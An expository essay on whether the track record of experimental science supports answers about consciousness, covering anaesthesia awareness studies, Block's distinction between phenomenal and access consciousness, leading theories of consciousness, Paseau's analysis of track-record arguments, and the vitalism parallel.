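# Experimental science and consciousness: what its track record supports and where its methods stop

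## The kinds of question science is asked about consciousness

Consciousness, in the sense that has troubled philosophers most, is experience, such as seeing a colour, feeling a toothache or hearing a voice in a dream. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) traces the idea of treating it as a strictly biological problem back to a 1902 article. The present research programme took shape around 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for a search for the brain activity that goes with experience. Since then researchers have run many experiments and proposed, by one count, over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. Experimental science has settled many questions that once seemed beyond it, including questions about heredity, and people disagree about whether that record is a reason to expect the same for consciousness. They disagree partly because they use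 the word "consciousness" in asking several questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

### Five questions about one patient

Before an operation, the anaesthetist gives the patient a drug to bring on unconsciousness, usually adds a second drug that paralyses the muscles, and passes a breathing tube into the windpipe. A paralysed patient lies still whether awake or not. In the 1970s an anaesthetist named Tunstall introduced a way to check, called the isolated forearm technique. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm to keep the drug out of the forearm. That hand can still move, and someone asks the patient to squeeze with it.

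In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues (2017) used the isolated forearm technique on 260 adults at six sites, shortly after intubation. Twelve squeezed on command, and five of them squeezed a second time to signal that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients whom the researchers questioned after surgery remembered any of this. Such a patient raises at least five questions.

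1. Is the patient conscious? The evidence is behaviour, such as a squeeze on command, together with any brain measurement that researchers have first checked against people who can answer.
2. What is the patient experiencing? Here the main evidence is what the person tells us, at the time or later.
3. Which brain activity goes with the experience? Researchers look for it by recording the brain in conditions where the experience differs and as little else as possible does.
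4. Why does that activity go with experience at all? Findings about the brain bear on this only when joined to a theory that connects the activity to experience, and whether any experiment could supply the connection is a matter of dispute.
5. What is experience? Evidence bears on this indirectly, through arguments about which view of the world best fits everything else that people have found out.

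The squeeze is fairly good evidence that a patient is conscious, though an arm can move for other reasons. The University of Sydney (2022) described a later study of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 as the largest international study of its kind. In that study, 37 patients (11 per cent) responded. The researchers also spoke a nonsense statement to the patients. Thirteen patients responded only to the command, but four responded only to the nonsense. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies with a much higher response rate. In that analysis, 393 of 1,131 patients (35 per cent) responded at some point, though the studies differed so much that the total is only a rough guide.

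A still hand is weaker evidence of unconsciousness than a squeeze is of consciousness. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a patient who squeezes has to perceive the command, be sufficiently aroused, select an action and have a working path from brain to muscle. If any of these fails, the hand stays still, and an observer can't tell which one failed. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* reports that patients in these studies do not move the free hand of their own accord, though one might expect someone who wakes during surgery to do so to raise the alarm.

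A person can also be conscious in a way that no command would reveal. Anaesthesia researchers distinguish connected consciousness, in which a person experiences the surroundings, from disconnected consciousness, in which the person's experience has little or nothing to do with them, as in dreaming. Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, gave healthy young men one of two anaesthetics, raising the dose until each man no longer pressed a handle in response to any of ten recorded sentences. Holding the dose steady, they then tried to wake the men by calling their names or shaking their shoulders, and asked the 29 of 39 who woke what had been going on in their minds. In 80 per cent of the interviews, the man reported some experience from the time he had been unresponsive, although this figure includes reports of having experienced something without being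 able to say what. Most often the men described dreams, or scenes that mixed in things they remembered from the laboratory.

What people report about such experiences depends a good deal on when they are asked. Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026), in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, reviewed 157 studies and found that 3 to 8 per cent of patients in large clinical trials typically recalled a dream, against 40 to 80 per cent in many laboratory experiments. They attribute the gap mainly to method, and people do report more dreams when asked right after waking than when asked later. The dreams were mostly pleasant and ordinary, about family, holidays or work, but people given ketamine more often described floating, distorted time or leaving their bodies. A patient who reports nothing the next morning may have dreamed and forgotten, or may have had no experience at all. Chauhan and Khan judge that no bedside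 monitor can yet reliably distinguish these two cases.

Scheinin and colleagues also scanned the men's brains, and their results depended on which states they compared. Blood flow across large parts of the frontal and parietal cortex was lower under anaesthesia than in the same men without the drug. But it was also lower in men who were sedated and still answering, so the drop could not be what separates responsiveness from unresponsiveness. When the researchers compared responsive and unresponsive periods at similar drug levels, they found a smaller network made up of the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain), the cingulate cortices along the midline and the angular gyri towards the back. They call this network critical for human consciousness. That seems to claim a little too much, because most of the unresponsive men they interviewed had been having experiences. The comparison identifies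 activity that goes with awareness of the surroundings. To find activity that goes with having any experience at all, researchers would need to compare dreaming with experiencing nothing, and, as Scheinin and colleagues say, it is hard to confirm in an experiment that a person was experiencing nothing.

Even if that experiment found the right network, it would leave open why the network's activity goes with experience and what experience is. These two questions are easy to confuse. A scientist might discover a law that a certain pattern of activity always brings a certain experience, which would be a kind of explanation, without knowing whether the experience is itself physical. But if pain simply is a certain pattern of activity, there may be little left to explain about why the two occur together, just as we don't need to explain why water is always found where there is H2O.

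### Phenomenal and access consciousness

The question of whether the patient is conscious can be read in two ways. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished them in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), and most later writers use his terms. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Block says this can't be defined without circularity, only pointed to with near-synonyms such as "experience" and examples such as pains, sights and smells. A state is access conscious if its content is available for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block treats speech as the least essential of these uses because he wants to allow that a chimpanzee can have access-conscious states.

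Block's best-known example concerns whether phenomenal consciousness can occur without access consciousness. You are deep in conversation when, at noon, you realise that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside and has been for some time. On Block's account, you were phenomenally conscious of the noise all along, because you were hearing it and it was part of what your morning was like. You became access conscious of it only at noon, when it became available for you to think about and act on.

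The same morning can be described in other ways. Perhaps you did not experience the drill until noon, when you noticed a trace that your brain had stored without any experience. Or perhaps the noise was available to you the whole time and you merely made no use of it (though you may have been raising your voice over it). Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, a reply published alongside Block's article, argued that neither the drill nor Block's other cases show the two kinds of consciousness separating, and that on some tendentious but not implausible readings the two terms refer to a single phenomenon. What you say at noon fits all of these descriptions. Block concedes that the example rests on introspection. He uses it only to show that the concepts differ, which is a weaker claim than critics sometimes suppose, and he leaves the burden of proof with anyone who thinks that they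 refer to the same thing. They might, and in a lecture the following year, *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (1996), Block compared them to the concepts of water and H2O, which are different concepts of one substance.

When the patient with the free hand squeezes on command, the squeeze indicates that the words reached whatever in the brain controls deliberate action, which is evidence of access. It is a further inference that the surgery hurt, in the sense that there was something it was like for the patient. That inference is very natural when a person has just signalled pain, but the hand movement alone does not establish it.

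### The hard problem and the views of what experience is

David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, used the name "hard problem" for the question of why brain activity comes with experience. Chalmers contrasted it with the "easy" problems of explaining what a conscious creature can do, such as tell stimuli apart, combine information, report its own states, direct its attention and stay awake. These are easy only by comparison, and Chalmers expected them to take a century or two, but researchers know that a solution would be a mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is why performing these functions comes with experience. Chalmers used the example of Crick and Koch's proposal that neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness, perhaps because they bind the colour, shape and motion of an object together. Even if the oscillations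 do this, and occur whenever a person has an experience, one can still ask why binding should feel like anything.

Philosophers' views on what experience is fall into a few families. Physicalists hold that everything, including experience, is physical or wholly constituted by the physical. Dualists hold that experience is something over and above the physical, however closely the two go together. Epiphenomenalists, who are usually dualists, hold that brain activity causes experience but experience has no physical effects, so the patient's pain plays no part in moving the hand. Panpsychists hold that experience, or some very simple forerunner of it, is a basic feature of the physical world and exists far beyond brains. Illusionists, most of whom are physicalists, deny that phenomenal consciousness exists as people ordinarily conceive of it, and try to explain why it seems to. They accept that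 patients are in pain but deny that pain has the special inner quality that makes it look so hard to explain.

None of these views is a theory of the brain, so a physicalist and a dualist can read the same scans, agree on which network matters for consciousness, and still disagree about whether consciousness is physical.

### Four scientific theories

The theories that researchers test in the laboratory are more specific. Four of them come up most often.

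According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain, which makes it available to many systems at once, including those for speech. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a system's integrated cause-effect structure, or how its parts constrain one another as a whole, and a quantity called phi measures how much consciousness there is. In higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the brain also represents that state, so consciously seeing red requires both a visual representation of red and a representation of that visual representation. In recurrent processing theory, a sight becomes conscious when signals travel forward through the visual areas and also back from later areas to earlier ones.

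Leading proponents of these theories debated in public in 2022. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) presents their positions, and the following table draws on the proponents' summary of their own commitments.

| Theory | What its proponents aim to explain | What kind of thing consciousness is | Role of attention and thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | Which processes need consciousness, and what a person experiences at a given moment | A function: flexible sharing of information across the brain | Attention is necessary |
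| Integrated information | Why consciousness is present or absent, and why each experience feels as it does | A cause-effect structure, and not a computation or a process | Neither is necessary |
| Higher-order | Why a person has an experience or lacks one | A function: representing or monitoring one's own states | Some monitoring is necessary, though it may be automatic |
| Recurrent processing | What a person experiences at a given moment, in vision above all | A function, which recurrent signals carry out in most brains | Neither is necessary |

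The disagreements in the table are about more than which part of the brain to look at. Mudrik and colleagues concluded that the debate had brought out more controversy than agreement, even about what consciousness is and how to identify a conscious state. In 1995 Block and Chalmers both objected that the psychologist Bernard Baars, whose work introduced the idea of a global workspace, had set out to explain experience but produced a theory of access. Stanislas Dehaene, who presented the neuronal version at the debate, holds that what we call consciousness is a computational property, so he would not accept that broadcasting leaves experience out. Two researchers can therefore agree about what happens in a patient's brain when the hand squeezes but disagree about whether they have explained an experience or only the movement.

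### What is at issue

People disagree about whether the general success of experimental science carries over to consciousness, so that scientists' record on other subjects is by itself a reason to trust them on this one. They also disagree about which of the five questions experiments can answer. The two disputes are connected because most of what scientists have got right concerns what is present, what it does and what goes with what. It is not obvious how far success with those questions is a guide to success in explaining why there is experience or what experience is.

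## What a good track record can show

Some people trust scientists on consciousness because scientists have been right about so much else. That is a judgement about reliability. A method's reliability is the share of its answers that are true, over a stated class of questions. If a doctor correctly identifies 90 out of 100 rashes, her reliability on rashes of that kind is about 90 per cent. We learn little from that figure about how well she would identify heart murmurs.

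A method's success rate also depends on how one describes the method. The right description is hard to settle, as philosophers found with process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) argued that this theory has no content until someone specifies which process is meant.

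In their example, a woman named Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. That particular sequence of events happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and Smith's belief came about through many types at once. She was using her eyes, and she was judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, which may be more reliable than vision in general. She was also identifying a tree through a solid object, a windowpane, and people are generally bad at identifying trees behind solid objects.

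Conee and Feldman asked for a general rule to pick out the type of process that counts. Without one, they say, talk of "the relevant type" is like saying that the suitable type of horse wins races and then using the results to decide which horses were suitable. Everyday categories are too broad, since a hasty glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories don't pick out a single type either, because one act of seeing is an electrochemical, a perceptual and a visual process. If the process is described so narrowly that only its exact causes count, a crank can count as being as reliable as an expert. Suppose Smith recognises an elm by the tiny notches on its leaves. Jones counts the same notches, divides by six, gets nine, and believes that nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves that look like that, both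 are responding to a perfectly reliable sign.

*The generality problem for reliabilism*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, gives a simpler case with three levels of description. Someone who believes there is a computer in front of them has formed the belief by vision, by vision in good conditions, and by vision in good conditions at this place and time. According to the version on PhilArchive, the belief is moderately justified if the process that counts is vision, highly justified if it is vision in good conditions, and impeccably justified if it is vision in good conditions at this place and time, since that process occurs once and yields one true belief.

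We can likewise describe a brain-imaging study of pain in several ways. It is a piece of experimental science, like measuring the charge of the electron, and an experiment on human beings, like a drug trial. It is also an attempt to find the brain activity that goes with an experience people report, and researchers have pursued that systematically only since about 1990. Each description puts the study in a class with a different track record, and the narrowest class has few settled answers to count. Experimental science has no single success rate that we could apply to consciousness.

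Questions, like methods, belong to many classes, which creates what philosophers call the reference class problem. A sixty-year-old who smokes and swims every day belongs to the classes of sixty-year-olds, smokers and daily swimmers, and the share of people who live to eighty differs among them. Philosophers often treat this as a defect of theories that define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects rival theories, or at least those informative enough to guide reasoning. He proposed that a probability is always relative to some condition, which removes part of the puzzle but leaves us to decide which condition to use. Suppose someone asks why a certain pattern of brain activity goes with pain. We could class this with questions about heredity and digestion, on which biologists have an excellent record, or with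 questions about what numbers are, on which experimenters have no record. Much of the disagreement about consciousness is over which classification is right.

Philosophers also dispute how far the generality problem extends. Bishop argued that it affects every plausible theory of justified belief, and Conee (2013) replied in *The specificity of the generality problem* that some theories escape it. The reply doesn't help anyone who argues from a track record, because they have to use a success rate, which requires choosing a class.

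### Comparing science with philosophy

It is easier to compare two methods on the same questions than to find the success rate of either. Paseau (2024), in *Trumping Naturalism Revisited*, examines an argument of this kind, which can be set out in three steps:

1. Science has an excellent recent track record.
2. Other kinds of inquiry, philosophy among them, have a much worse one.
3. So, if science endorses a claim, one should believe it.

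Paseau calls the conclusion Trumping Naturalism, because on this view a scientific result always overrides a philosophical argument against it. Here, science endorses a claim when the claim is highly confirmed and follows from the core of an established science by reasoning that scientists accept. Science would not endorse the existence of God merely because every scientist believed in God. It also doesn't endorse either side of an open dispute, so someone who follows the rule has to accept evolution but need not take a side on whether species change gradually or in bursts.

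For the poor record of philosophy, people usually cite a passage in *Parts of Classes* (1991) by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis imagines telling mathematicians that they must change their ways because philosophers have discovered that there are no classes (collections of things, which mathematicians use constantly). If the mathematicians asked for credentials, the philosopher could point to these other discoveries:

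- motion is impossible;
- no one can conceive of the greatest conceivable being as failing to exist;
- it is unthinkable that anything exists outside the mind;
- time is unreal;
- evidence has never made any theory at all probable;
- a theory that fits all possible evidence ideally cannot be false;
- it is an open scientific question whether anyone has ever believed anything.

Paseau illustrates the reasoning with two ways of predicting tomorrow's noon temperature, where a prediction is right if it comes within two degrees Celsius. One person spins a roulette wheel and predicts whatever number comes up. Another predicts that tomorrow will be the same as today. After a few months, anyone would trust the second person more, even without a theory of the weather. People who use the track record argument think science compares to philosophy roughly as the second method compares to the first.

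The temperature comparison works because both people answer the same question every day and a thermometer shows who was right. Scientists and philosophers have seldom tried to answer the same question about consciousness, and nobody has a comparable way to check answers about what experience is. Daly and Liggins (2011), in *Deferentialism*, add that the argument ignores evidence we already have. We know what was wrong with Zeno's arguments against motion, and we can check whether a new philosophical argument has the same fault. We can't check a spin of the roulette wheel for bad reasoning, so we have only the wheel's record to go on.

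Paseau considers seven objections, beginning with two that are easy to answer. One is that science and philosophy cannot conflict because they deal with separate subjects. But physicists' results contradict some things non-scientists believe. Relativity, for example, conflicts with the common-sense view that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the observer.

Another objection is that philosophy fails by definition, because subjects that start to succeed, as psychology did in the late nineteenth century, break away and take a new name. Paseau replies that we call some methods unscientific without first finding out whether they fail, and that the rule concerns the methods we now call unscientific, whatever people may call them later.

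### The pessimistic induction

A harder objection is that the record of science is poor. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed a dozen theories that worked well in their day but relied on things we now think do not exist. These things include the humours of ancient medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning was supposed to release), caloric (a fluid supposed to be heat), the ether that was supposed to carry light, and the vital forces of physiology. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms refer to real things, there were half a dozen successful ones whose terms do not. Many readers have concluded that today's successful theories are probably false too, an inference known as the pessimistic induction.

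The guess of six to one isn't based on a count, and even an accurate count might not show that success is a poor sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* sets out a reply by Peter Lewis. Suppose that every true theory is successful, that only 5 per cent of false theories are, and that 1 theory in 50 is true. Of 1,000 theories, 20 are then true and successful, and 49 of the 980 false ones are also successful. Only 20 of the 69 successful theories are true, or about 29 per cent. Success is still a good test, because it weeds out 95 per cent of the false theories. If half of the 1,000 theories were true, the same test would leave 500 true theories and 25 false ones.

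Critics have also objected that Laudan's examples are old and hand-picked. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists accept 72 per cent of them, have abandoned 15 per cent and still debate the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pessimist doubts the very theories that scientists accept now. Ludwig Fahrbach estimated that the abandoned theories date from the first 5 per cent of all scientific work, and that the best theories of the last 50 to 80 years have hardly changed. Brad Wray replied that someone could have said much the same in 1890 or 1950 and would have been wrong. Wray's reply works only if scientists are no closer to the truth now than they were then, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it implies that general relativity is as likely to be abandoned as the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy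 were.

Paseau replies that the pessimistic induction and the track record argument mostly concern different claims. Laudan grants that scientists have been very successful with observable matters, and whether things move is observable. Other items on David Lewis's list, such as whether evidence can make a theory probable, concern assumptions that all scientists share. Some parts of deeper theories will probably survive, and since we can't tell in advance which, Paseau thinks we should lower our confidence in any one part only slightly.

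This is a good defence of the claim that scientists are right about motion. It helps less with consciousness, because a claim about what experience is concerns underlying reality, as the claims about caloric and the ether did. Setting aside immature sciences, as defenders of physics sometimes do, does not help the science of consciousness either, because a field with some 200 competing approaches is hardly mature itself. Laudan objected to that move even for physics, since the ethers came from mathematical physics, which is as mature as any science.

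Paseau also briefly addresses the suggestion that good philosophers already reason exactly as scientists do, so the two can't disagree. Even if that is so, one can restate the rule to cover the sort of claim that scientists investigate or assume, and it still counts against the same philosophical conclusions.

### Idle wheels

Even if we accept the rule and believe whatever science endorses, we still have to work out what it endorses, because scientists often state their theories along with claims that play no part in the theories' success. Paseau calls such a claim an idle wheel. When physicists established in the mid-nineteenth century that energy is conserved, Lord Kelvin explained that energy is God's gift to the world, so only God can add to it or take it away. Physicists kept the principle and dropped his explanation without losing any predictions, so the experiments that confirm the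 principle do not confirm his theology.

Other cases are harder to judge. Most scientists write as though the world exists independently of minds. Idealists deny this, but they can accept every equation and measurement as describing a world that depends on minds. Someone who wants to use science against idealism has to show that mind-independence contributes to science's success, which is a philosophical task.

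Those who answer Laudan often argue that caloric and the ether did not contribute to the success of their theories, and that the parts that did contribute survived. Philosophers of science have therefore looked for a test of when a claim contributes to a theory's success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Vickers proposed that a hypothesis earns no credit for a prediction if it helps to derive the prediction only because it implies a weaker claim that would have been enough. For example, caloric theorists assumed that heat is a material substance, but on this view they could have derived their successful predictions from weaker assumptions. Vickers worried that the test might be too strict, since one can often weaken a claim until only its mathematical structure is left.

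To apply the test to pain, suppose that researchers find a network that is active whenever people are in pain, and use it to predict which patients will report pain. A physicalist says that the pain is the activity, while a dualist says that the activity gives rise to the pain according to a law of nature. The prediction requires only that the activity and the pain occur together, which both views imply. Its success therefore supports that shared claim, but neither physicalism nor dualism. The physicalist can reply that one thing is simpler than two things joined by a law, and that scientists prefer simpler theories. That may be a good argument, but it relies on simplicity, and the successful predictions don't help either side with it.

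Some ethicists use a track record to argue for utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being. Many of its early supporters held views that were controversial then and seem clearly true now, such as that women should have equal rights. Dung (2025), in *Track Record Arguments in Normative Ethics*, finds that such a record can in principle be a reason to use a theory to guide decisions, but that there are further obstacles to concluding that the theory is true.

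### Weighing science against other grounds

Paseau's next objection is to the rule itself. A poor record is a reason to trust a method less, but not necessarily to give it no weight. Paseau imagines a cautious person named Kath, who watches the two ways of predicting the temperature and adjusts her confidence in each. At some point she is 70 per cent confident in same-as-today and 20 per cent confident in the roulette wheel. The gap widens as more evidence comes in, but she never reaches 100 per cent or zero.

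Kath could treat science and philosophy in the same way, by using this rule for her confidence in a claim:

confidence = s × d1 + (1 − s) × d2

Here d1 is how strongly scientific standards support the claim, d2 is how strongly other standards support it, and s is the weight Kath gives to science. Paseau suggests 0.9, or another number close to 1, for s. Suppose scientific support for a claim is 0.95, other support is 0.1, and Kath believes a claim when her confidence is above 0.9. If she went by science alone, she would believe it. But her rule gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865, so she does not believe it, even though she gives science nine times as much weight as everything else.

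Kath is surely reasonable, and Paseau points out that she is behaving as scientists recommend, since they hold that no claim is beyond doubt. So the track record argument doesn't show that science should always override philosophy. But this doesn't help philosophy much. If scientific support rose from 0.95 to 0.99, Kath's confidence would be 0.901 and she would believe the claim. She would also believe it if she instead gave science a weight of 0.95, which would bring her confidence to about 0.908. With these numbers, philosophical doubts change whether she believes the claim only when scientific support is only slightly above the threshold.

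### Schools of philosophy

Paseau's last objection is that whether philosophy has a poor record depends on who judges it. Philosophers disagree widely, as a 2009 survey of about 2,000 of them confirmed, and each judges the past by their current standards. A philosopher who now thinks Zeno's argument against motion is unsound will think it was also unsound in Zeno's day, and most philosophers have always taken it as a puzzle rather than a proof. The same goes for Anselm's eleventh-century argument that God must exist because nothing greater can be conceived, which critics answered soon after he made it.

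The twentieth-century philosopher Karl Popper held that evidence can refute a theory but never make it probable. Most philosophers since the late eighteenth century have disagreed. Popper's followers think this majority misjudged what philosophical standards supported, rather than that the standards themselves failed. In their view, the arguments Popper published in 1935 would have been just as good in 1835. Likewise, a dualist today may think philosophy got something right when Descartes argued in 1641 that mind and body are distinct, while a physicalist sees a mistake that good philosophical reasoning could have exposed at the time.

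Paseau accepts that philosophy has sometimes failed by anyone's standards. In the early nineteenth century, the argument that only a designer could explain the complexity of living things was very strong, but it lost most of its force when Darwin supplied another explanation. Still, Paseau thinks there are far fewer such failures than David Lewis's list suggests.

The objection seems weaker for someone who has not yet taken a side. If philosophers are evenly divided among four incompatible views of what experience is, at most a quarter of them are right, and one can know that without knowing which. Paseau accepts that disagreement may be a serious problem for philosophy but treats it as a separate argument, because it concerns present opinion and not the past. To show the difference, Paseau imagines a community in which half the people use the roulette wheel and half use same-as-today. Each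 year another 1 per cent of the community switches to the wheel, so after 50 years everyone uses it, though its record is as bad as ever. The example does show that people can all come to agree on a method that works badly, but an undecided person has reason to worry about both disagreement and a bad record.

### What follows for consciousness

Paseau concludes that little survives beyond the platitude that science is generally more credible than other kinds of inquiry. Still, the platitude implies that when scientists have a firm answer to the exact question being asked, we have a strong reason to accept it over a philosophical argument to the contrary. For example, if experiments firmly established that sedated people who still answer questions have reduced blood flow in the frontal cortex, a philosopher whose theory implied otherwise should give up the theory.

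Scientists have no such answer to why any brain activity goes with experience, so Kath has no figure to put in for d1. If she put in zero, she would be treating the lack of a result as evidence against every proposed answer. She also can't put in a high figure because scientists have been right about heredity, which is a different kind of question. That would be like judging the doctor's skill with heart murmurs by the record on rashes.

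Scientists' lack of an answer now is a poor reason to think they will never find one. In 1823 Jean-Louis Prevost and Jean-Baptiste Dumas wrote that, since every attempt to isolate the colouring matter of blood had failed, it was almost certain that no one would ever find it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physiologist Charles Richet recalled this prediction in 1895 in reply to critics who had declared science bankrupt, because chemists had isolated the substance, haemoglobin, forty years after it was made. It is a separate question whether past successes also make it likely that consciousness is physical. Someone who predicted in 1823 that chemists would succeed would have been right, but could not have learned from their earlier successes what haemoglobin was.

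## From past scientific success to a physical account of consciousness

Chemists' earlier successes made it likely that haemoglobin was an ordinary chemical substance even before anyone isolated it. Some physicalists argue similarly that scientists have found so many other things to be physical that conscious experience probably is too. In *A Case for Physicalism about the Human Mind* (2007), which Internet Infidels published online, the philosopher Andrew Melnyk gives a short version of this argument and traces it to a 1959 article by J. J. C. Smart.

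### Melnyk's induction

Melnyk uses "physical" in a wide sense, in which a thing can be physical in two ways. It may belong to a kind that physicists could in principle define in their own basic terms. Or it may be physically realised, meaning that it belongs to a kind defined by a job and does that job purely through the working of physical laws. A kidney, for instance, is anything that filters blood, and a human kidney filters blood because of what its particles do. In a narrower sense, even a kidney wouldn't be physical, because the word "kidney" doesn't appear in fundamental physics.

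The argument then has three steps:

1. There is strong evidence that everything in chemistry, biology, geology, meteorology and astronomy is physical in this wide sense, and so is everything else that doesn't involve minds.
2. Each of these kinds of thing is an instance of the generalisation that all phenomena are physical.
3. So there is some evidence that all phenomena, including mental ones, are physical.

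Philosophers call this an enumerative induction, because it supports a generalisation by listing cases that fit it. Melnyk compares it to an inference about plants. If biologists found that every non-carnivorous plant runs on biochemical processes, they would have some evidence that carnivorous plants do too. Melnyk claims only that the argument about minds provides the same kind of evidence, and adds a separate argument based on how mental activity depends on the brain.

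Melnyk's list of successes contains nothing mental, and it even leaves out social phenomena because minds partly make them up. These omissions weaken the argument only if the feature that sets the missing cases apart bears on the conclusion. A sample of plants with no carnivores can still support the conclusion that all plants are biochemical, because eating flies makes no difference to whether a plant is biochemical. But suppose a botanist examined only plants that don't feed on other plants, found that they all made their own food from sunlight, and concluded that every plant does. The botanist would be wrong about broomrape, a parasite that has no chlorophyll and takes its food from the roots of its neighbours. Physicalists think that being mental has no bearing on whether a phenomenon is physical, while their opponents think it does, much as being a parasite bears on whether a plant needs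 sunlight.

Melnyk considers the objection that the physical nature of rocks and livers is irrelevant because it surprises nobody, whereas it would be very surprising if thoughts and feelings were physical. Melnyk replies that the earlier discoveries were surprising, since each kind of rock or animal might have consisted of its own unique sort of matter. Aristotle thought that the heavens and the earth did not even share basic ingredients. As late as 1925, the philosopher C. D. Broad could plausibly suggest that chemical phenomena were something over and above physics, and some people resisted a biochemical account of growth and metabolism well into the twentieth century. These results look obvious only because we grew up with them, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. *Mysterious Answers*, a sequence of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls science's track record excellent and raises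 the question of whether people still need to worry about hindsight bias in science.

History supports this reply. People have often been wrong about what could turn out to be physical, so the mere feeling that consciousness could not be is weak evidence. But an opponent needn't rely on that feeling. Once something filters blood, there is no further question of whether it is doing a kidney's work. Physicalists and dualists disagree about whether pain is like this. Melnyk sketches an account on which it is. Having an ache in the shoulder might just be representing damage there, using a different system of representation from the one we use in thinking. Melnyk calls this kind of account promising but doesn't claim that it is true. If it is, the induction covers pain as well as kidneys. Someone who thinks that pain is more than any job has no such reason to count kidneys as evidence about pain.

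The phrase "fundamental physics" also raises a difficulty known as Hempel's dilemma. If it means today's physics, the generalisation is probably false, because physicists will probably revise their theories. If it means the physics of the distant future, nobody knows what that will include, and it might include experience. In *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, Gyenis (2025) starts from a generalised form of the dilemma and proposes a new definition of physicalism. Gyenis compares theories by their empirical structure, and counts one theory as dependent on another if the second's empirical structure refines the first's. Gyenis argues from the history of science for this kind of physicalism and holds that the argument is compatible with the pessimistic induction. The resulting claim seems more modest than Melnyk's, because it concerns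 how theories are related. A dualist who thinks that laws of nature tie every experience to some brain activity could perhaps accept much of it.

### The case for a parallel with vitalism

A single earlier problem that looked just like consciousness is more persuasive than a long list of scientific successes. The usual candidate is vitalism, the view that living things depend on something beyond ordinary physics and chemistry, such as a vital force. In *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, LaPorte (2008) found that most people who draw the comparison do so in a line or two, and treated the philosopher John Searle as its clearest spokesman. "We've been in this situation before in the history of science," Searle said in a lecture. People once could not see how mere matter could be alive, and many thought that no chemical account could ever explain it. According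 to Searle, the puzzle went away because biologists learned so much about the mechanisms that it became hard even to reconstruct the old question. He expects the puzzle about neurons and feelings to disappear in the same way.

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Dennett uses the comparison with vitalism to argue against Chalmers's division between the easy problems of consciousness and the hard one. He imagines a vitalist telling molecular biologists that reproduction, development and growth are among the easy problems of life, and that solving them all would still leave life itself unexplained. Hardly anyone now thinks that anything would remain to be explained, and Dennett calls Chalmers's division an "illusion-generator".

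Patricia Churchland objected to giving consciousness a special place. Churchland (1995), in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, pointed out that neuroscientists did not yet understand in satisfying detail how networks of neurons produce any of the brain's complex capacities. They couldn't fully explain how people walk or pole-vault, let alone how they are aware. In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, she argued that philosophers lacked convincing grounds for setting experience apart as the most difficult problem about the mind. If so many capacities remain unexplained, the lack of an explanation for pain is weak evidence that consciousness is special. But the same observation somewhat weakens Melnyk's induction, because successes in explaining mental capacities would be its most relevant instances, and on her account there were few complete ones to cite in 1995.

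### Whether vitalists were asking the same kind of question

Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), rejects the parallel with vitalism. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could perform the functions of living things, such as growing, healing and reproducing. Biologists answered that doubt by finding the mechanisms. People who raise the hard problem already grant that the brain performs its functions, so finding the mechanisms would not answer their objection.

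Dennett claimed that if Chalmers's argument against reducing consciousness to the physical were sound, a parallel argument would prove vitalism. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, sides with Dennett, holding that the comparison has merit and calls for scepticism. In the comparison's favour, Chalmers's description of life may owe something to hindsight. We find it natural to think of life as a collection of functions, but perhaps because vitalism failed. In 1800, people may have found it just as natural to think of growth and reproduction as signs of life and not as what life consists in. If people's concept of life changed as biology advanced, their concept of experience might change too.

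Judging this requires knowing what vitalists believed, and LaPorte shows that they believed many different things under one name. Some of their claims failed, and others are still held today.

| Vitalist claim | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Only living tissue can produce organic chemicals | Chemists refuted it by making such chemicals from inorganic materials |
| Only a vital factor can regulate an embryo's development | Biologists rejected it, though for a long time without a full account of development |
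| Special forces, absent elsewhere in nature, maintain living tissue | Biologists rejected it, since nobody found the forces |
| Consciousness is a property of an immaterial life spirit | Biologists ignore it, but some philosophers still defend a version |
| Free agency is a property of an immaterial life spirit | Biologists ignore it, but some philosophers still defend a version |
| Biology cannot be reduced to chemistry and physics | Biologists and philosophers still debate it |
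| Life is an emergent property, which arises from the parts but is in some way new | Many biologists and philosophers accept some form of it |

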